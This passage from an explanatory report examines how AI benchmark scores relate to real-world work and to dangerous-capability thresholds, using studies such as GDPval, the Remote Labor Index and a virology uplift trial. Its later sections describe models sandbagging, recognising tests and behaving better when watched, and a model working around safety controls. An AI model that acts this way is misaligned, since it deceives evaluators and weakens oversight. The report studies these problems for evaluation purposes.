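| 50 | 45 | 40 |
| 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 70 | 57 | 60 |
| 80 | 75 | 70 |
| 90 | 73 | 80 |

The best-fitting straight line is

share accepted = score − 10

The benchmark ranks these models almost perfectly. Only the top two swap places, so 27 of the 28 pairs agree and Kendall's tau is 0.93. The predictions are less impressive, missing by 3 to 7 points. The usual measure of these misses is the residual standard deviation, √(216/6) = 6 points. The 216 is the sum of the squared misses, and the 6 is the number of models minus two, because fitting the line means estimating its slope and intercept.

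Now a ninth model scores 55, the average of the first eight. The line gives 45%. A 95% prediction interval is a range that should contain the result for a new model 95% of the time, and it extends on either side of the prediction by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

where s is the residual standard deviation, n is the number of models in the fit, x is the new model's score and x̄ is the average score. S is the sum of the squared distances of the eight scores from their average, which is 4,200. The multiplier t is 2.45 for eight models. Because the new model's score is average, the last term is zero, and the interval extends by 2.45 × 6 × √1.125, or about 16 points. The firm can therefore expect its engineers to accept somewhere between 29 and 61% of the model's work.

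If the firm needs at least 40%, a model with a score of 50 would have only an even chance of being good enough, because the line reaches 40% at that score. The lower end of the interval reaches 40% only at a score of about 66.

Adding models to the fit has limited benefit. With 100 models and the same scatter, the interval would still extend about 12 points either way. Having each model attempt more repairs may help more. If each attempted only 70, chance alone would typically shift its share by about 6 points, which would explain all the scatter in the example.

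### Why the newest models are the hardest to predict

If the next model scores 98, higher than any model in the fit, the line predicts 88%, and the formula gives an interval of 18 points either way, from 70 to 106%. An acceptance rate cannot exceed 100%, so the line must bend somewhere. A curve that levels off at 100% would avoid impossible values, but the eight models provide no evidence about where it should start to bend.

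The formula also accounts only for scatter around the line and assumes the line continues to hold. That assumption is weakest for frontier models, the most capable at any time, because their developers may have trained them in new ways and they may make mistakes that older models didn't. On a saturated benchmark, a model can also become much better at real work while gaining only a point or two. Yet buyers and regulators most want predictions for frontier models, because there has been no time to see how they perform in use.

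### Comparing models with paid professionals

The most direct method is to build the benchmark from paid work, so that the score itself comes close to measuring the real-world result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, does this for office work. It covers 44 mainly digital occupations with high total pay, such as editors and real estate brokers, drawn from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and other experts reviewed each task at least three times.

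For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's output with a professional's without being told which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

Two expert graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues showed GPT-5's losing entries to additional experts, they rated the model's work as actually better about 23% of the time and as bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time. Their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

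The researchers also converted the win rate into working time. Suppose a professional has the model try a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's version isn't better than a professional's. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the win rate and H is the professional's time without the model. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time, so the expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The model alone was 90 times as fast as the professional, but most of that advantage disappears once someone has to check its work and redo the failures.

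By this calculation, a model has to win about 28% of the time to save as much time as people spend reviewing its work. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed people down. At a 60% win rate, with the other figures unchanged, the average task would take about 275 minutes. However, the calculation treats every subpar but usable answer as worthless, which makes the model look worse, and leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which makes it look better. Nobody timed professionals working this way, and an expected time saving can turn out to be a slowdown, as it did in METR's first trial with developers.

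### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed. The researchers recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. After several rounds of review, they kept 240 projects, including animations, architectural drawings and product designs. The average project had taken a person 29 hours and cost $633, though half had cost $200 or less. The researchers keep all but ten of the projects private so that developers can't train models on them.

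Three graders compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of results that pass. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But nearly all the work failed, and two graders who each rejected 97% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers audited every result the graders had passed.

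In the first round, automation rates ranged from 0.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.5% for the agent Manus, a difference of about four projects, which is far too few to rank six agents. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had graders compare pairs of AI results and choose the one closer to acceptable, then converted these choices into Elo ratings. The ChatGPT agent ranked fifth by automation rate but third by Elo. A benchmark can clearly show that every model is far below a professional standard even when its main score is nearly useless for ranking them.

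The rates have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newest figures are in *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model it released in November.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
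| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

With 240 projects, the standard error of the newest rate is about 3 points, so that rate is clearly higher than Claude Opus 5.5's 21.3%. The difference between Opus 5.5's rate and GPT-6 Astra's 20.8% is one project.

Part of the rise comes from better elicitation. The agents in the first round had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised drafts until it approved one or the budget ran out. This setup is closer to how people use these models, but it means the table doesn't measure progress in the models alone.

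The rate also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of remote work, because the projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that involves talking to the client or working on a team. It doesn't measure the share of money at stake either, since every project counts equally, whatever its price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up 1.2% of the total price.

### Why the two give such different impressions

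In February 2026, the best models scored 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Someone who saw only one of these scores could come away with a very different view of whether AI was about to replace office workers than someone who saw only the other. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two benchmarks. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce a document or spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of visual and audio work, which models were much worse at. Its projects also come from real commissions, while experts devised GDPval's tasks for the test. Early agents may also have done badly on the Remote Labor Index partly because they lacked the right software.

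Brand and Burnham also cite task length as a factor, since GDPval's tasks take people about 7 hours on average. Length probably explains less than it appears to, and the kind of output seems to matter more. Models did win less often on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, yet they took minutes to produce some digital art that takes a person hours.

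Neither benchmark tests whether a model can work out what the job is, because both supply all the necessary information. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened GDPval's instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks and spend more time checking the results, much as programmers already do, but not that whole jobs disappear.

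An organisation can measure more directly whether models meet its needs by testing them on its own work. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the scoring rubric, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summed up the result as "not yet". Epoch AI then tested newer models, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own capability index. Eleven tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that a model can top a capability index and still fall short of what a particular employer needs.

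### An automated judge that got the order right

Human grading is slow, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI-made one. The researchers tuned the agent's threshold for acceptance on four earlier models until the agent's overall acceptance rate matched the human graders' rate of 3.3%. They then used the agent with that threshold to grade two newer models.

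| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, but its acceptance rates for the new models were two to three times too high. This is an example of the frontier problem, because a mapping that fitted the earlier models failed when the researchers applied it to better ones.

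The likely cause is that checking the work requires the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, so an agent that can't use the software well will miss the problem. Older models probably produced fewer convincing fakes, so the weakness had little effect on the calibration.

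Artificial Analysis runs an automated version of GDPval in which an AI model compares other models' answers with one another, but not with a professional's. As Brand and Burnham note, the resulting Elo ratings can't show how often a model matches a human expert.

### Testing whether a score predicts anything

Many benchmarks don't resemble any paid job, but their scores may still predict useful results. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a chosen outcome. Incremental validity is how much they improve on a forecast that people could already make. A typing test might predict who will do well as a secretary, but if applicants' references predict it equally well, the test may not improve the forecast.

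In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), Gevers and Daelemans tested both for commonsense benchmarks. They chose four popular ones: WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA. Each asks the model to pick the answer that fits everyday knowledge of people or objects. They also included a version of each in which they or other teams had removed or reworded items. They ran 23 models from six families on all eight benchmarks and on eight other tasks that ought to need common sense, such as recognising sarcasm, interpreting an indirect request or working out what a character wrongly believes.

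Scores on the commonsense benchmarks predicted performance on only a few of these tasks. They were most clearly linked to performance on False Beliefs, which is about characters' mistaken beliefs, and TRIP, which is about the physical consequences of actions. On some other tasks, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse. Among 23 models, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on another task by six places on average. The top three models on a benchmark and on a task typically had about one model in common, or none.

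The reworked benchmarks were cleaner than the originals but predicted no better. Three of them ranked the models much as before. The fourth, WinoWhat, is a reworded WinoGrande. It ranked the models differently, but its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. The benchmarks' names were not a reliable guide to what they predicted either, since those about social situations were not consistently the best predictors of social tasks.

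To test incremental validity, Gevers and Daelemans compared the benchmarks with a simple measure of general capability, which combined model size with scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science. After they adjusted for these and for model family, none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But 23 models is a small sample for so many adjustments, so the benchmarks may still have added predictive information that the study couldn't detect.

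A second analysis was more favourable. The researchers fitted a prediction to five of the six families, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each family had been left out once. This is a stricter check than leaving out single models, because models in a family tend to share strengths and weaknesses. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. Adding commonsense scores raised R² from about −0.28 to 0.48 on False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 on TRIP. On the sarcasm task and on CEI, which concerns what speakers feel, R² stayed negative whatever they added.

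So the commonsense scores did improve predictions for new model families, at least on two tasks, but perhaps not because they measured common sense. The general measure was weak. It covered three narrow areas of grammar, three of mathematics and logic, and a set of hard science questions, and on False Beliefs it predicted worse than guessing the average. HellaSwag and the other commonsense tests may simply measure general capability better, in which case a stronger general score, such as Epoch AI's index, could have predicted the results just as well.

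The eight predicted tasks were still multiple-choice tests, and some had very few items. CEI had 31, so chance alone could shift a model's score by 9 points and hide a real relationship. Even a strong correlation would show only that one test predicts another. To draw conclusions about customer service, for example, researchers would have to measure how well the same models served customers.

### Reweighting a benchmark to match people's preferences

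If a benchmark ranks models in the wrong order for some purpose, an evaluator can try giving more weight to the questions that matter for that purpose. Suppose model P answers the first two questions of a three-question test correctly and model Q answers only the third. With equal weights, P wins by two to one. But if users prefer Q, and prefer other models that answer the third question too, the evaluator has reason to raise that question's weight. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, Q beats P by 0.9 to 0.4.

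Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, automated this with a method called BenchAlign. A model's score is s = Σ wₘxₘ, where xₘ is its result on question m and wₘ is the question's weight. A computer then adjusts the weights to minimise the sum of

log(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

over all pairs of models in which people prefer the first model to the second. This quantity is large when the preferred model has the lower score and shrinks towards zero as its lead grows.

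The researchers had results for more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions. They couldn't ask people to compare so many models, so they simulated the preferences with reward models, which are AI models trained to predict which answers people would rate highly. The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 30 billion parameters. For helpfulness, as scored by a reward model called ArmoRM, reweighting raised the Spearman correlation with the target ranking from 0.33 to 0.71 and the share of pairs in the right order from about 60% to 77%. Choosing the single best-matching task from the existing benchmarks gave a lower correlation than reweighting, at 0.50.

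Weighting the questions worked less well with another reward model, where it raised the correlation between the benchmark scores and the reward model's ranking from 0.05 to 0.39. No choice of weights can capture a quality that none of the questions test.

The method needed roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to reach its best results. Gutierrez and colleagues also found groups of about 20 models that worked nearly as well as the full set, but they had to try many groups to find them and couldn't identify a good one in advance.

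Reweighting improves the order of the models, but the new scores don't measure how satisfied users would be with each one. The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so the reweighted scores, like LMArena's ratings, have no fixed zero. If users prefer Q to P, both may be excellent or both may be useless, and the learned weights would be the same in either case. Q's score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that users would be satisfied 90% of the time. A firm could still map the reweighted scores to satisfaction, which might reduce the prediction error, but it would first have to measure satisfaction for several models.

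### What each method costs

Comparing models with professionals is the slowest method because people have to grade each new model's work. For GDPval, OpenAI collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took over an hour unless a grader compared several models at once. Grading a Remote Labor Index project takes about 11 minutes, so three graders need around 140 hours in total to each grade all 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety also allowed up to $150 per project to run Claude Fable 5, or up to $36,000 for the full set.

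Once researchers have fitted a mapping from benchmark scores to real-world results, predicting a new model's results requires only running the benchmark. Fitting the mapping takes more work, because they first have to measure real-world results for enough models.

| Method | What it requires first | Work for each new model | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with professionals | Real tasks and professionals' results | Many hours of expert grading | Level, on the kinds of work sampled |
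| Mapping from an existing benchmark | The criterion, measured for several models | One benchmark run | Level, within the prediction error |
| Reweighted benchmark | A trusted ranking of many models | One benchmark run | Order, for the chosen preferences |

Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that the last row raises the question of why anyone with a trusted ranking would need a new benchmark. The best answer is that the weights can rank later models before anyone has collected preferences for them.

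### When developers start training for the score

A mapping describes how scores and results were related when they were measured, and developers can change that relationship. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions like those in the software firm's benchmark and raises its score from 55 to 75, but the model gets no better at repairs. The line now predicts that engineers will accept 65% of its repairs, with an interval from 49 to 81%, but they still accept 45%. Hong and colleagues compare such training to teaching a high school student to the SAT. If every developer did this to the same extent, the ranking would stay the same, but the mapping would no longer be accurate.

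The Remote Labor Index keeps its projects secret, which helps, but developers can still train on similar material. A benchmark can also use tasks so close to the real work that training for the test is training for the job. That is a good argument for the Remote Labor Index, since a model that learns to satisfy a demanding client on hidden projects will probably satisfy other clients. The argument depends on graders noticing fakes like the bathroom picture, and it doesn't cover the kinds of work the index excludes.

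The most reliable solution is to keep measuring the real-world result. The firm could have each important new model attempt a few dozen repairs and compare the results with the predictions, without repeating the whole study for each release. If recent models keep doing worse than predicted, the firm should refit the line to them or change the benchmark. This makes a mapping more expensive to maintain than a leaderboard, and the firm will always be least sure about the newest models.

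## Using scores to judge whether a model is dangerous

A company choosing between two models often needs to know only which is better. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs more than a ranking, because both models may be too dangerous or both may be harmless. That decision requires a level claim, so it depends on absolute reliability as well as real-world validity.

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, explains how Anthropic applied the policy. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain a known type of weapon and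 use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of weapon. Neither definition includes a benchmark score, so Anthropic has to argue from test results whether a model meets it.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) points to several provisions of the EU AI Act that rely on benchmarks. For high-risk AI systems, benchmarks inform the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For general-purpose models, they help to determine which ones have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore pose a systemic risk. The Act defines these capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a good ranking could help to identify them. But developers of these models also have extra duties, including assessing and reducing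 the risks, and for that they need to know what the model could help people do.

### Inferring that a danger is absent or present

A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would have scored well. Testers therefore need to elicit the model's best performance, because a model that fails with poor tools or too little time may succeed for a determined user. Refusals can also lower the score, so Anthropic runs many of these tests on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training that makes a model refuse. A model may also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging, and Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that developers can make a model do this. The tasks must also be no harder than the real act, because a dangerous model can fail a test that rejects methods that would work in practice.

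If a model could score well without having the dangerous ability, a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, just as passing a written driving exam doesn't show that someone can park. To rule this out, the test has to cover the steps at which real attempts usually fail.

Here is an invented example. Suppose that before the test, an evaluator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 20%. On a good test, 95% of dangerous models pass, and so do 30% of harmless ones. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

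(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.70) = 0.02

The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 95% | 30% | 2% | 44% |
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 30% | 13% | 33% |
| Saturated test | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |

Even the good test is much better at ruling out danger than at establishing it. Weak elicitation makes a fail far less reassuring. Once the test is saturated, nearly every model passes, so evaluators can no longer use it to rule out danger, and a pass isn't evidence of danger either.

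Anthropic has run into this problem outside biology. Its recent models beat the best human results on many of its automated tests of AI research skills, so the company no longer gives those tests much weight and didn't run them for Mythos 5.1. It still concluded that the model was below its threshold for automating AI research, based on how the model performed in staff's daily work and on the pace of the company's progress, which AI had not doubled for any sustained period. In a test of running online influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people.

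That may well be right, since persuading simulated people is weak evidence of persuading real ones. But if a low score would have counted as reassuring and a high one counts as inconclusive, no score could have counted as a warning. Developers could avoid this by stating before the test which scores would count as a warning and what they will do if the test saturates.

### A virology exam and a laboratory

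The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks difficult questions, with images, about working with viruses. Experts average 22.1%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The model evidently knows many answers that experts don't, but a beginner using it in a laboratory would also need to ask the right questions, recognise wrong answers and carry out the work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly measured uplift, the difference that access to an AI model makes to what people achieve. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. One group of 77 could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 could use the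 internet but not AI.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which participants had used AI.

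The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (significant) |
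| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The interval for that result runs from people with AI succeeding about a quarter as often as those without it to more than two and a half times as often, so the trial didn't rule out an effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

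Other results suggest the models helped somewhat. Participants with AI grew cells successfully about six days earlier, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled estimate of 1.42 uses more of the data, but the researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Overall, the evidence favours a modest benefit and makes an average benefit of more than about 2.6 times unlikely.

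The gap between exam scores and laboratory results has several plausible causes. Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, using technical terms that a novice might not know. When participants asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and novices may not have been able to spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better for showing how to handle cells. People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, so more access alone apparently wouldn't have closed the gap. The medical trial with members of the public had found a similar gap between how well models perform on their own and how much they help the people using them.

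These results can't show that today's models are harmless. The participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, got GPT-5 partway through, and had Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Models can now complete much longer tasks, as METR's time horizons show. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since people with better tools or more practice might get more help from a model.

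A large effect wouldn't have shown that novices could make a weapon either, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and didn't require participants to join the steps into one process. There is also no agreement on how much uplift counts as significant, so even if the figure of 1.42 were exact, it wouldn't establish whether a model had reached CB-1.

The trial gives one point on the curve relating VCT scores to uplift. To estimate the rest of the curve, researchers would need similar trials with models of different strengths, and each would take months.

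### How Anthropic reached its judgements in autumn 2026

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, but only as a precaution, and says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes it. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and on the VCT it scored far above the experts' average. Given these scores, Anthropic can no longer rule out the danger, so it applies safeguards even though the scores don't establish that the danger is present.

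The VCT results also show that a fixed cut-off can be easier to apply than a ranking. On Anthropic's updated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, but on the old version Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 5 scored 0.59. The ranking therefore depends on the version, while both models score well above the cut-off of 0.221 on either one. The cut-off is hard to interpret, however, because it is an average expert's exam score, and we don't know what level of danger that score represents.

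In another test, models must design DNA fragments that would get past the checks run by companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten viruses. This is weak evidence that the model lacks this ability, because the automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work. The grader may also accept designs that would not produce a working virus, so a high score would be weak evidence of danger too. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

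For CB-2, Anthropic used two automated tests of biological design and prediction. One compares models with 57 people from the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three quarters of them at designing RNA sequences and 90% at predicting how sequences would perform. Anthropic calls success on this task necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. The score also depends on elicitation, since the model did better on every measure when Anthropic gave it reports on eight earlier attempts, more time and twice as many tokens.

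The decision that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 was based mainly on people's judgements of its work. Experts tried to plan catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insights of a world-leading specialist). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it 0. No expert has yet given a model a 4. Reviewers said Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

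An exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease had less reassuring results. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a plan. The teams with plant specialists did slightly better overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With the model's help, the generalists largely made up for their lack of specialist expertise, at least on this task.

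The experts' findings support the conclusion that Mythos 5.1 can't replace a world-leading specialist, since it failed at things such a specialist does well. But the panel was small and its members sometimes disagreed widely. Anthropic is also slightly less confident in the result because it suspects that the helpful-only version used in these sessions was somewhat weaker than the released model.

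Anthropic bases some of its judgements on rankings. In June, it placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold for automating AI research because the model did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. A ranking can justify this conclusion if the stronger model is also below the threshold and the tests cover the relevant abilities.

The argument gets weaker when the new model is slightly better than the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, keeps that model below CB-2 partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. The Mythos 5.1 decision had relied on a comparison with Mythos 5, and Anthropic had called the decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than those on earlier models. Modest gains can add up even if no single step looks alarming. If each of ten releases were 5% better than the last,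 the tenth would be 63% better than the model that preceded the first.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the next decision, Anthropic's judgment in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubts that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

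The CB-2 threshold has also changed. A model used to reach it by significantly helping people develop new weapons, but now must be able to replace scarce specialists. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new version strictly harder to reach and objects that Anthropic presented the change as a clarification in the system card. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but saying that two models were both below CB-2 means little unless the reader knows which definition applied to each.

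Outside testing doesn't necessarily show whether a model stays within its developer's safety thresholds. METR (2026) examined Opus 5.5 before its release to estimate how much it might speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies, so it shouldn't be read as showing that the model passed.

### Asking experts to turn scores into probabilities

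When nobody can safely measure the harm itself, researchers can ask experts to estimate how it depends on a benchmark score. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this for cybercrime. Most of them work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. Their scenario is an attack on a large US company by a criminal group, and its expected annual damage is

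groups × attempts per group × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × damage per successful attack

Here p₁ is the chance of getting into the company's systems, p₂ is the chance of then developing and installing malware, and p₃ is the chance of achieving the group's aims after that. The study estimated only p₂. Forecasters in another study had estimated p₂ at 25% for a group without AI.

The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers chose five puzzles, whose times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours, and asked the experts to suppose that each in turn was the hardest one a model could solve. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle to give an estimate, discuss it in one of two groups and revise it. Seven experts completed the exercise, but the researchers left out the answers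 of two who had misunderstood the question.

The experts estimated that the models of the time raised p₂ to between 30 and 35%, and that a model able to solve nearly all of Cybench would raise it to between 40 and 65%. If nothing else in the formula changed, such a model would increase expected damage by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. It would probably help with other steps too, which would compound the uncertainty. If it raised each of the three probabilities by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, expected damage could increase by a factor of 4 to almost 18.

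The estimates varied widely mostly because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the final estimates were 55 to 60% in one group and 33% in the other. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems that puzzles leave out. More puzzles wouldn't settle this, as the researchers point out, but a trial in which people attempt a realistic attack with and without a model could.

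Five people's quick estimates are not enough to base a threshold on, and some participants felt inclined to raise their answers as the puzzles got harder. SaferAI's later *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts more time. The experts estimate each uncertain quantity in a scenario at five levels of AI capability, with a range for each estimate, and revise their answers after a discussion. This should reduce careless errors, but the link between score and harm will still be expert opinion until someone measures it.

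### When a model recognises the test

Developers also test how models behave, for example whether they deceive users or break into systems without permission. A model that recognises such a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence that the model will behave safely.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it believes are real, and never when it thinks it is being tested. If it recognises 60% of tests, evaluators will see misconduct in 4% of all tests. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises 80%, they will see misconduct in only 2%. The successor will rank as safer even though it behaves no better in real use, so test recognition can distort the ranking of models as well as estimates of how often each one misbehaves.

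Correcting scores for the effect of models recognising tests requires knowing how often they do so, and counting the times they mention it isn't enough. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

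Evaluators who only ask a model what it would do, without observing what it does, could get too favourable a picture of its conduct. A model may call an action harmful when asked about it and still take that action while carrying out a task.

Rare misconduct is hard to rule out even when models don't recognise that they are being tested. If evaluators see none in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 trials with no cases. Anthropic's monitoring of real use inside the company found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. Such monitoring covers far more situations than a test can, and under real conditions, but it detects misconduct only after it has happened and may miss some.

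### Safetywashing

A high ranking on a safety benchmark may also reflect general capability. Ren and colleagues argued this in a 2024 paper on "safetywashing", which means presenting ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. They found strong correlations between models' rankings on safety benchmarks and their rankings on general capability, which Eriksson and colleagues cite as a reason to doubt what such benchmarks measure. BBQ has the same problem, because models can lose points on this bias test through poor reasoning.

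A safety score can be accurate even though it correlates with general capability. A more capable model may make fewer harmful mistakes, and its users benefit whatever the cause. But the score alone can't show that the developer's safety work succeeded. If a new model gains 8 points on a safety test, and earlier models with the same improvement in general capability also gained 8, the safety work had no visible effect on the test. A developer who wants credit for that work should show that the model scores higher than its general capability would predict.

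### Who pays for a mistake

A developer's own interests may lead it to accept more risk than the public would. Suppose safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of H if the model is dangerous. They are worth having when the chance of danger is above C/H, which is 1% if the harm is 100 times the cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, it saves money by leaving the safeguards out until the chance reaches 10%. Between 1% and 10%, the developer would benefit from leaving out safeguards that the public would be better off having.

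This is why it matters who sets the threshold and who checks the evidence, as well as how good the test is. Koyejo notes that many of a regulator's tools, such as recalls and liability, take effect only after a model is in use. Koyejo suggests keeping deployment controlled and reversible when no adequate certificate exists. Anthropic, for example, controls deployment by giving vetted organisations access to Mythos models and everyone else a version with stronger safeguards. Developers can't reverse the release of a model whose weights anyone can download.

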